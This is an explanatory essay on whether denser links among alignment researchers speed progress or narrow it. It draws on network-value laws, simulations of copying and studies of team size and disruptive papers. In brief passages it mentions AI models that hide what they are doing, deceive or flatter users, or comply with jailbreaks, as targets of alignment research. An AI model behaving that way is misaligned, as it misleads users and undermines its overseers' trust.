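# Does denser connectivity among researchers speed alignment progress or homogenize it?

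## What connectivity means and how it could speed or narrow alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers look for ways to train models to be honest, detect models that hide what they are doing, and supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Alignment overlaps heavily with technical AI safety. Arb Research's annual survey of that field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, uses a working definition of technical AI safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm.

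AI companies do much of the alignment research, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each run several safety teams. University groups, nonprofits, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent researchers also take part. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers. It described a division of labour in which companies do the work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans.

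Alignment researchers read one another's papers, write some of them together and argue about the results. A researcher with many such contacts can reuse a colleague's finding sooner, but may also start to see the problem the way the colleague does. Whether closer contact speeds the field up or makes it more uniform depends partly on what "closer contact" means.

### Four kinds of connection

Connectivity is the number of working links, such as co-authorship, shared results or regular discussion, that join the researchers in a field. People who call a field "well connected" may have any of four things in mind:

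- Its teams are large, so that many people work on one project and sign one paper.
- Its teams have many ties to each other, because members of separate groups write papers together or talk regularly.
- Its results travel fast. Findings, code and failed attempts reach the whole field within days, even among strangers.
- Its members rely on common tools, such as the same test sets or the same AI models, and their work can grow alike even if they never communicate.

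A field can be well connected in one sense and poorly connected in others. A company team of forty that publishes nothing is large but isolated, while a lone author who posts drafts in public and talks to a dozen groups every month is well connected. Applying evidence about one kind of connection to another therefore requires further argument. For example, studies that associate small teams with more disruptive papers compare papers by their number of authors, which doesn't show how many contacts those authors had elsewhere. An experiment that varies who sees whose answers in a group of fixed size can't show what happens when teams grow. Co-authorship records make team size and outside contact even harder to separate, because analysts usually draw a link between every two authors of a paper. A single ten-author paper adds 45 links, even if none of the ten has ever worked with an outsider.

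Density is the share of possible links that exist. A field of *n* researchers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so if *m* links exist, its density is 2*m*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Ten researchers with 15 links have a density of 30/90, or one third, and an average of three links each. If the same ten formed a ring, each linked only to two neighbours, they would have 10 links and a density of 0.22. A complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, would have 45 links and a density of 1.

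Density doesn't measure how links are arranged. A group of ten with 15 of its 45 possible links has a density of one third. Those links could all be among six people, leaving the other four with none, or each person could have three links, with a path between any two people. News could reach everyone in the second case but at most six people in the first. Density also falls as a field grows, even if nobody loses a contact. If the group grew from ten to a hundred and each person still had three links, its density would fall from one third to 3% (150 of 4,950 possible links). For these reasons, network scientists also measure the average number of steps between two members, and call a network efficient when that number is small. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on how groups solve problems, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) caution against any general rule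 for how to connect a group, because a structure that helps with one task can hurt with another.

### Exploration, exploitation and homogenization

Tasks often reward a balance between trying new approaches and improving those already known to work. Researchers still call these activities exploration and exploitation, the names March (1991) gave them in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration covers search, experiment and risk-taking, while exploitation covers refinement, selection and execution. An alignment team exploits when it improves the data for a training method that already works fairly well. It explores when it asks whether a quite different source of evidence, such as a model's internal computations, could work better.

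A group that only explores collects half-developed ideas, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a passable method and never try a better one. March thought the second danger was more common, because exploitation brings surer and quicker rewards, and because practicing a method makes it work even better. This drift toward exploitation can happen without a network, but links between researchers might strengthen it by showing each of them which methods are working for everyone else.

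Homogenization happens when a field pursues fewer distinct approaches or when its researchers become less evenly spread among them. If a hundred researchers start out evenly split among four approaches and end up with 85 on one and five on each of the others, the field has become more homogeneous, even though all four approaches survive. That shift may be right if tests have shown the other three approaches to be poor, but it is a loss if the 85 converged before anyone had properly tested the alternatives.

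### How connection could speed research

Denser connectivity could speed up alignment research by bringing results to people who would otherwise have learned of them later or never. Someone who learns of a result may drop a project that would have repeated it, spot a mistake in it, or combine it with an idea of their own. Researchers then spend less time on solved problems and on work that rests on errors, and they reach the next result earlier.

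This works only if researchers tend to repeat one another's work when they are out of touch, have time to absorb what reaches them, and can tell a sound result from a faulty one. There must also be different ideas to combine.

Repeating work looks very wasteful in alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers now holds alignment back, and that the field has far more promising directions than people to follow them. If they are right, each needless repetition leaves another idea untested. This is their informed judgement, not a measurement, and they offer it as a reason to automate research. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team that unknowingly redoes an experiment also checks its result.

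The time it takes to absorb other people's work is a more serious limit. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) modeled this limit mathematically in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each of *N* researchers stands on some rung of a ladder of knowledge and acts, on average, once per unit of time, either copying someone on a higher rung or innovating to climb one rung alone. In the best-informed version, everyone can see who is ahead, so those behind copy the leaders and only the leaders innovate. Just after an advance, only one person is on the top rung, so the chance that the next person to act is on that rung is 1 in *N*. The chance rises to 2 in *N* once somebody has caught up, then to 3 in *N*, and typically on the order of √*N* people reach the top before one of them makes the next advance. The community climbs at about √(2*N*/π) rungs per unit of time.

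For a hundred researchers that comes to about eight rungs per unit of time, and for four hundred about 16, so four times the people give twice the speed. A hundred researchers take a hundred actions in one unit of time and spend about 92 of them catching up. Contact still helps a lot, because an isolated researcher in the model climbs only one rung in that time. It helps much less if people do not know where the good results are. When each researcher copies a random colleague, the speed stays below one and a half rungs according to the formula that Nunn and colleagues derive, however large the community is.

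This model has only one ladder, and no step on it is a mistake, so copying can waste a researcher's time but can never remove an alternative that the community will later need. The model therefore covers only how connectivity could speed research and cannot test whether it also narrows it.

Researchers need different ideas to combine, which suggests a limit to how much connectivity helps. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Derex and Boyd in which partly connected groups beat fully connected ones at innovations that required separately developed lines of work. The fully connected groups had less to combine because their members had been in contact from the start.

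### How connection could narrow research

In the argument for narrowing, the same link carries the same result, but the recipient sees that a colleague's approach is doing well and adopts it in place of their own. As others do the same, fewer approaches remain, and more researchers share the popular one's mistakes. Fewer people are then likely to notice those mistakes, because doing so often takes a different starting point. The field agrees early, and researchers can mistake that agreement for confirmation that the approach is right.

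This argument also depends on three assumptions. The first is that researchers respond to a success by copying the approach rather than learning from it and continuing with their own. The second is that apparent success is an unreliable guide to real success. The third is that an abandoned approach is slow to revive, for instance because nobody has kept up the skills it needs.

March showed in a simulation how imitation can make a group both more knowledgeable and more alike. The simulated organization had 50 members, who held beliefs about 30 facts, each with two possible values. Members started with random beliefs. In each round they adopted some beliefs from an official code, and the code moved towards the views of members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. Eventually all members held the same beliefs, some of them possibly false. When members adopted the code slowly, the organization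 took longer to settle but ended up knowing more, because the code could improve only by drawing on members who disagreed with it, and fast learners soon stopped disagreeing.

In March's model, the members of an organization have no direct links to one another, and a shared code alone makes them uniform. The model is therefore most relevant to common tools and shared doctrine, and it shows that a sparse network of personal contacts does not prevent these from making researchers uniform.

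In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists collected data, fitted small neural networks to them as "theories", and copied parts of each other's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fit the data they had, while Louis and Dubova could also compare it with the truth. Theories generally fit the scientists' data better than they fit the truth, and the gap widened as the problem grew more complex.

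In simulated communities whose members strongly preferred to copy whatever seemed most successful, predictions became far more alike. The median distance between two members' predictions was 5.45, compared with 20.74 in communities with little such preference. A stronger preference improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) but made the best quarter worse (−0.57) and barely changed the average (−0.05). That tradeoff might be acceptable in a field that mainly needs to avoid bad work, but probably not in one that still lacks a central idea.

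However, Louis and Dubova's finding is about whom scientists copy, not how many contacts they have. A link lets researchers copy each other, but their habits and incentives determine whether they do. The two arguments are therefore compatible. The same exchange of results can save one researcher a wasted year and persuade another to abandon a good idea. Which effect is larger depends on how well researchers can judge the results they receive.

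### What is different about alignment

Judging results is unusually hard in parts of alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually train it, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do harm once deployed, and they cannot safely deploy it to find out. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what these imply. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on many such questions is systematically flawed.

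This does not hold for the whole field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers to work on failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Fast sharing would probably do more good on the benchmarked problems, where a poor method soon gets a poor score, and carry more risk on the others, where a persuasive method can spread without being right. The difference is one of degree, because even a benchmark is only a substitute for behaviour in use.

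Shared errors also do more harm in alignment than in most sciences. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in physics, later experiments have often corrected earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in an ether that carried light, but gave it up after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment may not get such a correction in time, because the event that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe. If all ten rest on one assumption about how AI systems behave, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a one in five chance of resting on a false assumption. The chance that all ten do is about one in ten million if their assumptions are independent, but one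 in five if they share a single assumption.

Time may also be short. Arb Research recorded in 2025 that leaders of several AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated by dates ranging from 2027 to 2035. A near deadline makes every saved month more valuable and favours improving existing methods, since new approaches take longest to produce results. It also leaves less time to start again if the favoured method fails. OpenAI acknowledges both pressures, saying that alignment research must "keep pace and scale diversity", and it wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. Outside funding alone does not guarantee such work, because independent researchers who use the companies' models and read their papers may think much as the companies do.

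### Publication and progress

Much of the evidence on connected researchers comes from counts of papers or citations, but a field can publish faster without getting closer to a solution. Nunn and colleagues call the number of papers a poor proxy for progress in knowledge. They note that the number of papers published each year has grown exponentially for a century, while estimates of knowledge based on citation networks have grown more slowly.

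Homogenization could also increase the number of papers. Once most researchers share a method and a benchmark, a new paper needs only a variation on the method and a better score, and reviewers know how to assess it. A finding that well-connected researchers publish more would therefore be equally consistent with faster progress and with narrowing. Distinguishing the two would require measuring whether the results hold up or how many different approaches produced them. In alignment, more papers can even hinder research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a larger body of evidence makes it harder to see which findings depend on the same assumption.

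## How much each added connection is worth

The best-known rule for how a network's value depends on its size is Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers. If all of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links among *n* members are worth the same, the network's value is proportional to the number of links, which grows roughly as *n*². Doubling the membership therefore about quadruples the value.

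The law counts all possible links, whether or not anyone uses them. Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, defends this with the example of a phone that can call only the emergency services. People buy such a phone for a call they may never make, so a connection can be valuable without being used. For a researcher, the equivalent is being free to write to any colleague when a question comes up. The links people actually use are much rarer. *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) makes this point about social networks, where users typically connect with only a fraction of the people they could reach.

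Two other laws give very different growth rates for a network's value. Under Sarnoff's law, which *Revisiting Network Value* (2023) traces to the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff in the 1940s, a broadcast network's value is proportional to its audience. Under Reed's law, value grows as 2ⁿ, because *n* members can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. Reed acknowledges that members cannot use most of these groups, because their total money and attention grow only in proportion to their number.

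### When some links are worth more than others

The square law's weak point is its assumption that all links are worth the same. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) proposed that value grows as *n* log *n* instead, and *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006) explained the reasoning for a wider audience. The reasoning uses Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in word counts, in which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on.

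Suppose a member ranks all contacts by how many messages they send. The top contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, and the *k*-th 1/*k*. A member of a network of *n* people then gets

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1) ≈ ln *n* + 0.58,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant matters little in a large network, so each member gets about ln *n* and the whole network is worth about *n* ln *n*. The rules come apart quickly as a network grows:

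| Rule | What produces value | Growth from 100 to 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | Each member of the audience | 10-fold |
| Odlyzko and Tilly | Links, the *k*-th best worth 1/*k* | About 15-fold |
| Metcalfe | Links, all worth the same | About 100-fold |
| Reed | Possible groups | 2⁹⁰⁰-fold, a number with 271 digits |

These figures are for a growing network, but the same assumptions can be used to estimate the value of denser links in a field of fixed size. If a hundred researchers each go from 10 links to 20, density doubles from about 0.10 to 0.20. If all links are worth the same, the total value doubles too. Under the 1/*k* rule, each researcher's value rises from 2.93 to 3.60, a gain of 23%, and those 20 links provide about 70% of the value of links to all 99 colleagues. The case for denser connectivity therefore depends on the links researchers have not yet made being nearly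 as good as the ones they have.

Scientists' links look very unequal. *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers* (2015) examined more than 166,000 collaboration records and found mostly weak, short-lived ties and a smaller number of extremely strong partnerships. Those partnerships were associated with higher output and more citations, though productive scientists may also find it easier to keep good partners. The finding is evidence against all links being equally valuable, but it doesn't establish that the *k*-th link is worth exactly 1/*k*.

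Another weakness of the 1/*k* rule is that it may undervalue larger networks, because it sets the value of the best contact at 1 whatever the network's size. A researcher's best possible collaborator may be a much better match in a field of a thousand than in a field of a hundred, and the network's value would then grow faster than *n* ln *n*.

### Mergers and Metcalfe's replies

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also argued from how operators decide whether to connect their networks. When a network of *m* members connects with one of *n* members, each of the *m* gains *n* new contacts and each of the *n* gains *m*. If all contacts are worth the same, both networks gain *mn* in value, so their operators should want to connect them whatever their relative sizes. In practice, operators of large networks often refuse to connect with small ones, or ask for payment. The *n* ln *n* rule predicts this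 reluctance. If a network of 1,000 joins one of 100, the larger gains 1,000 × ln 1.1, or about 95, while the smaller gains 100 × ln 11, or about 240.

The economist Leo Van Hove objected that this argument overlooks gains per member. Under the square law, both networks gain 100,000, which is 1,000 for each member of the small network but only 100 for each member of the large one. By connecting, the large network may also give up its main advantage over a rival. It could reasonably demand payment before connecting even if the square law were true, so such refusals don't show which rule is right. The same imbalance would arise if a small group of alignment researchers joined a much larger field, because each member of the group would gain far more contacts than each of their new colleagues.

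Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, defended his law against its critics but conceded that it had never been evaluated numerically, "certainly not by me". He had used the idea on a slide around 1980 to persuade early customers to try Ethernet networks big enough to be useful, and he wrote that it applied mostly to smaller networks approaching a critical mass. If each of *N* members costs *C* to connect and each connection is worth *A*, total cost is *CN* and total value is *AN*², so the network is worth more than it costs once *N* exceeds *C*/*A*.

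Metcalfe challenged his critics to fit *n* log *n* to real data, but he also suggested that *A*, the average value of a connection, might fall as a network grows. If *A* falls in proportion to (ln *n*)/*n*, then *An*² grows in proportion to *n* ln *n*. Both sides can then use the same formula and disagree only about how fast *A* falls. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* quotes Metcalfe's concession that the law "may be optimistic" for very large networks, and observes that an average American's telephone would hardly gain value if everyone in China and India got one.

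### The tests on Facebook and Tencent

Metcalfe tested his law in 2013 on ten years of Facebook data. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, extended the test to 2020 and added Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They measured a network's size by its monthly active users and its value by the company's annual revenue. For each law they chose the constant that gave the best fit, then expressed the typical error as a percentage of the range of revenues.

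On the Facebook data, the error was 14.3% for *n* log *n*, 5.7% for the square law and 2.6% for a cube law. On the Tencent data, the errors were 16.4%, 10.9% and 8.5%, and a fourth-power law reduced the error to 7.7%. In *Metcalfe's Law*, the essayist Gwern considers Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments poor and takes data of this kind as support for Metcalfe. He still thinks the law is too dangerous to guide strategy on its own, because a network may have to become enormous before the effect matters and may lose some of its efficiency as it grows.

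These companies' revenue did not grow as *n* log *n*, but the data don't establish a law about links. For Facebook, the square law fitted best in every period ending by 2013 and the cube law in every later one. The exponent in a true law of size should not change over time. Between 2013 and 2020 Facebook's users grew 2.3-fold and its revenue 11-fold, and anything else that raised revenue in those years, such as better advertising tools, would look like an effect of size. Tencent's revenue rose from $45.5 billion to $54.1 billion in 2019 while its users fell slightly, which no law based on the number of users can explain. Zhang and Xu suggest that the value created by each user may have risen, or that the company turned more of that value into revenue. Costs at both companies also grew roughly as the cube of the number of users, so the fit does not show that larger networks made better use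 of their money.

The evidence is weaker still for research, because revenue measures what customers paid the company, not what members gained from one another. Advertisers supplied 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2020, and they will pay for a user's attention whether or not the user learns anything. A link between two researchers is valuable only if it leads to knowledge they would otherwise have got later or not at all. Zhang and Xu mention a hypothesis closer to science, from Weis and Jacobson, that returns on funded projects shift from linear to geometric growth as the projects become more connected. For citation networks, *Revisiting Network Value* instead proposes a "sublinear knowledge law", in which knowledge grows more slowly than the network.

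### The cost of keeping a link

A working connection between researchers takes time they could otherwise spend on experiments. In *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* (2006), a referee of the article by Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly raised a similar problem with mailing lists, which can become less useful to everyone on them as they grow and the load of messages increases.

The 1/*k* rule can be extended to include the effort of keeping up links, as in this original illustration, which is not a published result. Suppose the best link is worth 1 and keeping up each link takes effort equivalent to *c*. A researcher gains from the *k*-th link as long as 1/*k* is greater than *c*, and so should keep about 1/*c* links. If *c* is 0.05, that is 20 links, which are worth 3.60 in total and take effort equivalent to 1.00, for a net gain of 2.60.

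If each researcher has 20 links, density is 0.20 in a field of a hundred people and 0.02 in a field of a thousand. Density can therefore fall tenfold while every researcher keeps the best number of contacts. Linking everyone to everyone would be a mistake in both fields. In the smaller one, each researcher's 99 links would add 5.18 in value and take away 4.95, a net gain of only 0.23. In the larger one, 999 links would add 7.48 and take away nearly 50.

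Better communication tools would lower *c*, but the returns diminish here too. Halving *c* to 0.025 doubles the best number of links to 40 but raises the net gain only from 2.60 to 3.28. The illustration also overstates the value of dense networks in one respect, because it ignores whether the other person wants the link. A famous researcher may be the most useful contact for fifty people but have time for only ten of them.

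Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, tracked co-authorship over decades in nine fields, from string theory to influenza research. The number of links grew as the number of authors raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.38, so a field with ten times the authors would have between 11 and 24 times the links. For comparison, it would have 10 times the links if the number per author stayed constant, and about 100 times if every author were always linked to every other. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the growth they found "densification" because the average author has more co-authors in a larger field. But the field's density, meaning the share of possible links that exist, still falls to between 11% and 24% of its earlier level when the number of authors grows tenfold.

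Papers with very many authors can supply some of the extra links. *Structure dynamics of evolving scientific networks* (2020) found that the density of physics co-authorship jumped when papers with more than 1,000 authors appeared.

Bettencourt and Kaiser also found that most authors in a field became joined in one large cluster once the average author had roughly two to four co-authors. Before that point, a new link often connects separate clusters, while after it most new links join people who are already connected through colleagues. New links are therefore likely to help results spread most while a field is still split into separate clusters. Metcalfe similarly thought his law applied best near critical mass.

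### Brooks's law

Metcalfe's law treats each pair of members as a source of value, but more pairs also mean more coordination work. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) gives the usual explanation, that coordination takes more effort as teams get larger. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to consult each other, and fifty form 1,225.

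The evidence on whether people produce more in larger teams is mixed. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied 201 open-source software projects, chosen to cover the whole range of team sizes, with more than 100,000 developers and over three million recorded changes. Output per developer fell strongly as teams grew, and changes in who edited whose code could explain the fall. Other researchers have reported the opposite from similar data, and *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* argues that output can grow faster than team size. Gote and colleagues showed that careless selection of projects could produce a positive relationship where none existed. Small teams may still be an exception. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size, though the advantage began to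 shrink above ten members.

Total output can rise even as output per person falls. Brooks's law also concerns people whose work must fit together in one product, which connects them much more tightly than reading each other's papers does. It therefore applies better to a large alignment team building one training system than to scattered groups that exchange results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a related claim about conceptual work, that alignment researchers do not "stack".

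AI may increase this overhead. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models teams whose members each direct AI agents. In the model, each member produces much more, which gives colleagues more to check and integrate, so the paper predicts smaller and more autonomous teams. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found communication overhead even in teams made up only of language models.

### What a chance contact can bring

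Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, has a much more favourable view of connection. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?* (2024), he brought up Metcalfe's law and summed up his own career as "more connections equals just better stuff happening". He once posted a paper on his web page with a note about a question he could not answer, and two days later a reader emailed to say that an existing paper would solve it.

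Tao's other example is a conversation over tea at a research programme in Los Angeles in about 2005. Emmanuel Candès mentioned that he and Justin Romberg had reconstructed a test image almost perfectly from the kind of limited data that a faster MRI scan would provide. Tao thought this was impossible and went home to prove that it was. Halfway through the proof he noticed that one of his assumptions was false, and he and Candès then worked out why the method succeeded. According to Tao, scans that used to take three minutes can now take 30 seconds.

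These are one very successful mathematician's memories, and people remember productive conversations better than unproductive ones. The memories still show a problem with ranking contacts by how many messages they send. The reader who solved Tao's question would have come last on such a list, and a researcher who kept only the top 20 contacts would have cut that reader off. Posting work in public keeps such contacts possible, and reaching a thousand readers takes the author little more work than reaching ten.

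Tao also described how, when eleven mathematicians prove a theorem together, each has to check the work of the other ten, because an error in one step can ruin the whole proof. Proof-checking software can take over that job and let strangers collaborate without trusting each other. Alignment researchers have no such checker for their fuzzy questions. On those questions, each connection takes more work to use well, and the best number of connections may be lower than in mathematics.

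In both of Tao's stories, the other person knew something he did not. Candès had a result from image processing that looked wrong to Tao, who worked on random matrices, and that surprise led to the discovery. The laws of network value don't account for differences in what people know. They add up the assumed values of the links, so a link between two people who have read the same papers and hold the same opinions can count for as much as the one between Tao and Candès. If years of contact led everyone in a field to think the same way, the field would have as many members and links as before, so each formula would give the same total.

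## Team size and disruptive research

Citations give some evidence of whether researchers are opening new lines of work or adding to existing ones, because later authors choose which earlier papers to mention. Counts of members and links can't show this. Since 2019, people who study science itself have used citations to ask whether small or large teams do more to change a field's direction. In October 2026, two groups published opposite answers.

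### How the disruption index works

Both groups began with the disruption index, D, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. When later authors cite a paper without the works it built on, it has apparently taken those works' place. When they cite it together with those works, it has apparently added to them. To calculate D, analysts count three kinds of later papers:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
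- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R).

It runs from −1 to +1. Papers with positive scores count as disruptive, and those with negative scores count as developmental.

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper that has two references, A and B. Six of the ten cite neither reference, and four also cite A. Another ten papers cite A or B but not the paper itself. The paper's D is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10), or 0.10. Now suppose the paper had a third reference, C, which is cited by two of the six and by ten papers not yet counted. The counts become 4, 6 and 20, and D falls to (4 − 6)/30, or −0.07. The paper now counts as developmental, although its content and the later papers are the same.

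In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) illustrate the index with two famous physics papers, chosen because they have similar numbers of citations. In 1987 Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed a model of self-organized criticality, in which a system reaches a tipping point on its own. Later authors mostly cite that paper without the earlier work it cites, and its D is 0.86. In 1995 Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter found near absolute zero, in sodium gas. Later authors nearly always cite their paper along with earlier work, including the papers by Bose and Einstein that the idea came from, and its D is −0.58. Wolfgang Ketterle, a coauthor, shared a Nobel Prize for this research, so a negative score doesn't mean that a paper is minor.

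Wu and colleagues also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers. The 104 papers named as disruptive had an average D of 0.215, and the 86 named as developmental averaged −0.011. The index therefore agrees with expert judgement on clear cases. Most papers are less clear-cut and score very close to zero. Review articles average −0.0009, and the original papers they review average 0.0008. That difference of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, separates the 46th percentile from the 77th.

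### What small and large teams produced

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects dating from 1954 to 2014. They could calculate D for about 24.2 million papers, 2.5 million US patents and 26,900 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For software, they counted copying a project's code as citing it. In all three groups, D fell as teams grew. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, the average D percentile dropped by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

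Smaller teams were also more likely to write the most disruptive papers. Of the papers by solo authors, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of those by teams of ten. If team size made no difference, both shares would be 5%. But papers by teams of ten were 50% more likely than that 5% baseline to be among the most cited 5%.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the relationship between team size and disruption arises because different kinds of scientists, or different kinds of projects, end up in large teams. The relationship remained when they compared papers by the same person and adjusted for publication year and topic, when they used the number of figures in a paper to separate theoretical from empirical work, and when they removed self-citations. In a preprint of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have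 Disrupted It*, D fell by 0.00027 per added team member across all scientists and by 0.00018, about two thirds as much, among papers by the same scientist.

Both applicants and patent office examiners cite earlier inventions, and the patent result depends on whose citations are counted. In the preprint, D falls with team size when only applicants' citations count, but rises when only examiners' do. Wu and colleagues used applicants' citations because they think examiners point to competing technologies rather than the ones an inventor built on. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the sign of the result depend on an assumption about why people cite.

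Papers in about 90% of disciplines showed the decline. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, whose researchers publish largely at conferences, while the database covered only journals. This gap matters for AI alignment, which overlaps heavily with computer science and whose researchers also tend to publish through conferences and preprints.

Small teams also tended to cite older and less popular papers than large teams did. Of solo papers, 7.2% were among the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. Small teams' papers also took longer to attract attention. This suggests that small teams explore more, while large teams do more to exploit existing ideas.

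Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need steady funding and success to pay their bills, so failure does them more harm. They also cite experiments in which people in larger groups produce fewer ideas and reject outside views more often. Their own data don't record what happened inside any team, so Wu and colleagues can't show which explanation is right.

### Evans's advice to funders

In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans urged funders to act like venture capitalists instead of big banks. He said they should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" because most attempts at discovery fail, so funders need to bet on many.

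Wu and colleagues counted how many people wrote each paper but did not measure the links between teams. Their study therefore offers some evidence for the advice to keep research efforts small, but none for keeping them disconnected.

Evans's argument about gambling does depend on those links. Suppose a funder supports 20 small efforts, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough. If the efforts are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 64%. If they all rely on one idea that has a 5% chance of being right, the chance stays at 5%. Splitting a large team into 20 small ones therefore gains little if they all continue with the same idea. One large organization could get much of the benefit by letting its members pursue separate ideas.

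Wu and colleagues also examined 477,702 papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Among these papers, small teams were just as likely as large ones to produce developmental work. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write what they think reviewers want, or teams may feel bound to follow the plan that won the grant. Any of these could also affect a grant programme for independent alignment researchers, so a funder that wants unusual ideas may need to change how it selects and supervises projects as well as team size.

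### Reference lists and citation windows

The main challenge to the 2019 study is that reference lists have grown much longer, which pushes D scores towards zero whatever a paper contributed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average *Nature* article had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists bring more outside papers into N_R, which enlarges the denominator of D.

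Petersen and colleagues tested this on 18,644 articles published in *PNAS* from 2011 to 2015, when authors could choose between the normal format and a longer, online-only one called PNAS Plus. The two groups had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the longer articles averaged 57 references instead of 41. Their D scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the whole gap. This is good evidence that longer reference lists push D toward zero. But Petersen and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores, so the test doesn't show that longer lists turn disruptive papers into developmental ones.

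They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations, and the effect of team size largely disappeared. Teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on D than teams of two. Petersen and colleagues also criticized the use of percentiles. Because so many scores lie near zero, a tiny change in D can move a paper past millions of others, which makes a small effect look large. The review articles above show that they are right.

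Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the new result came from counting citations for only five years. Small teams' papers take longer to gain citations, so a short window misses much of their influence. Using the same statistical model, they reproduced the positive slope with a five-year window, but the slope turned negative once papers had ten years of citations and remained negative at 20 and 25 years. To check whether differences between older and newer papers explained the change, they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long window, and the slope reversed again.

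The reply also lists 13 checks from the 2019 study, on matters such as journal, topic and self-citation, but none covers the number of references. The new analysis adjusts for that number, so it is stronger evidence for the original finding than the 13 checks are.

In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how much such choices matter. They analyzed 108,322 papers published from 2000 to 2005 in 320 ways, one for each combination of the disputed choices. Larger teams had significantly lower D in 69% of the analyses and significantly higher D in 12%. Leibel and Bornmann reproduced each side's result by applying that side's methods to the same papers.

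Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the 60 versions they considered plausible, which compared each author's papers with one another, adjusted for citations and used a window of at least ten years. Larger teams had significantly lower D in 58 of the 60, and significantly higher D in none. But the effect was tiny. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally in practice. This may not hold in every field, because 81% of the papers were in biology and medicine.

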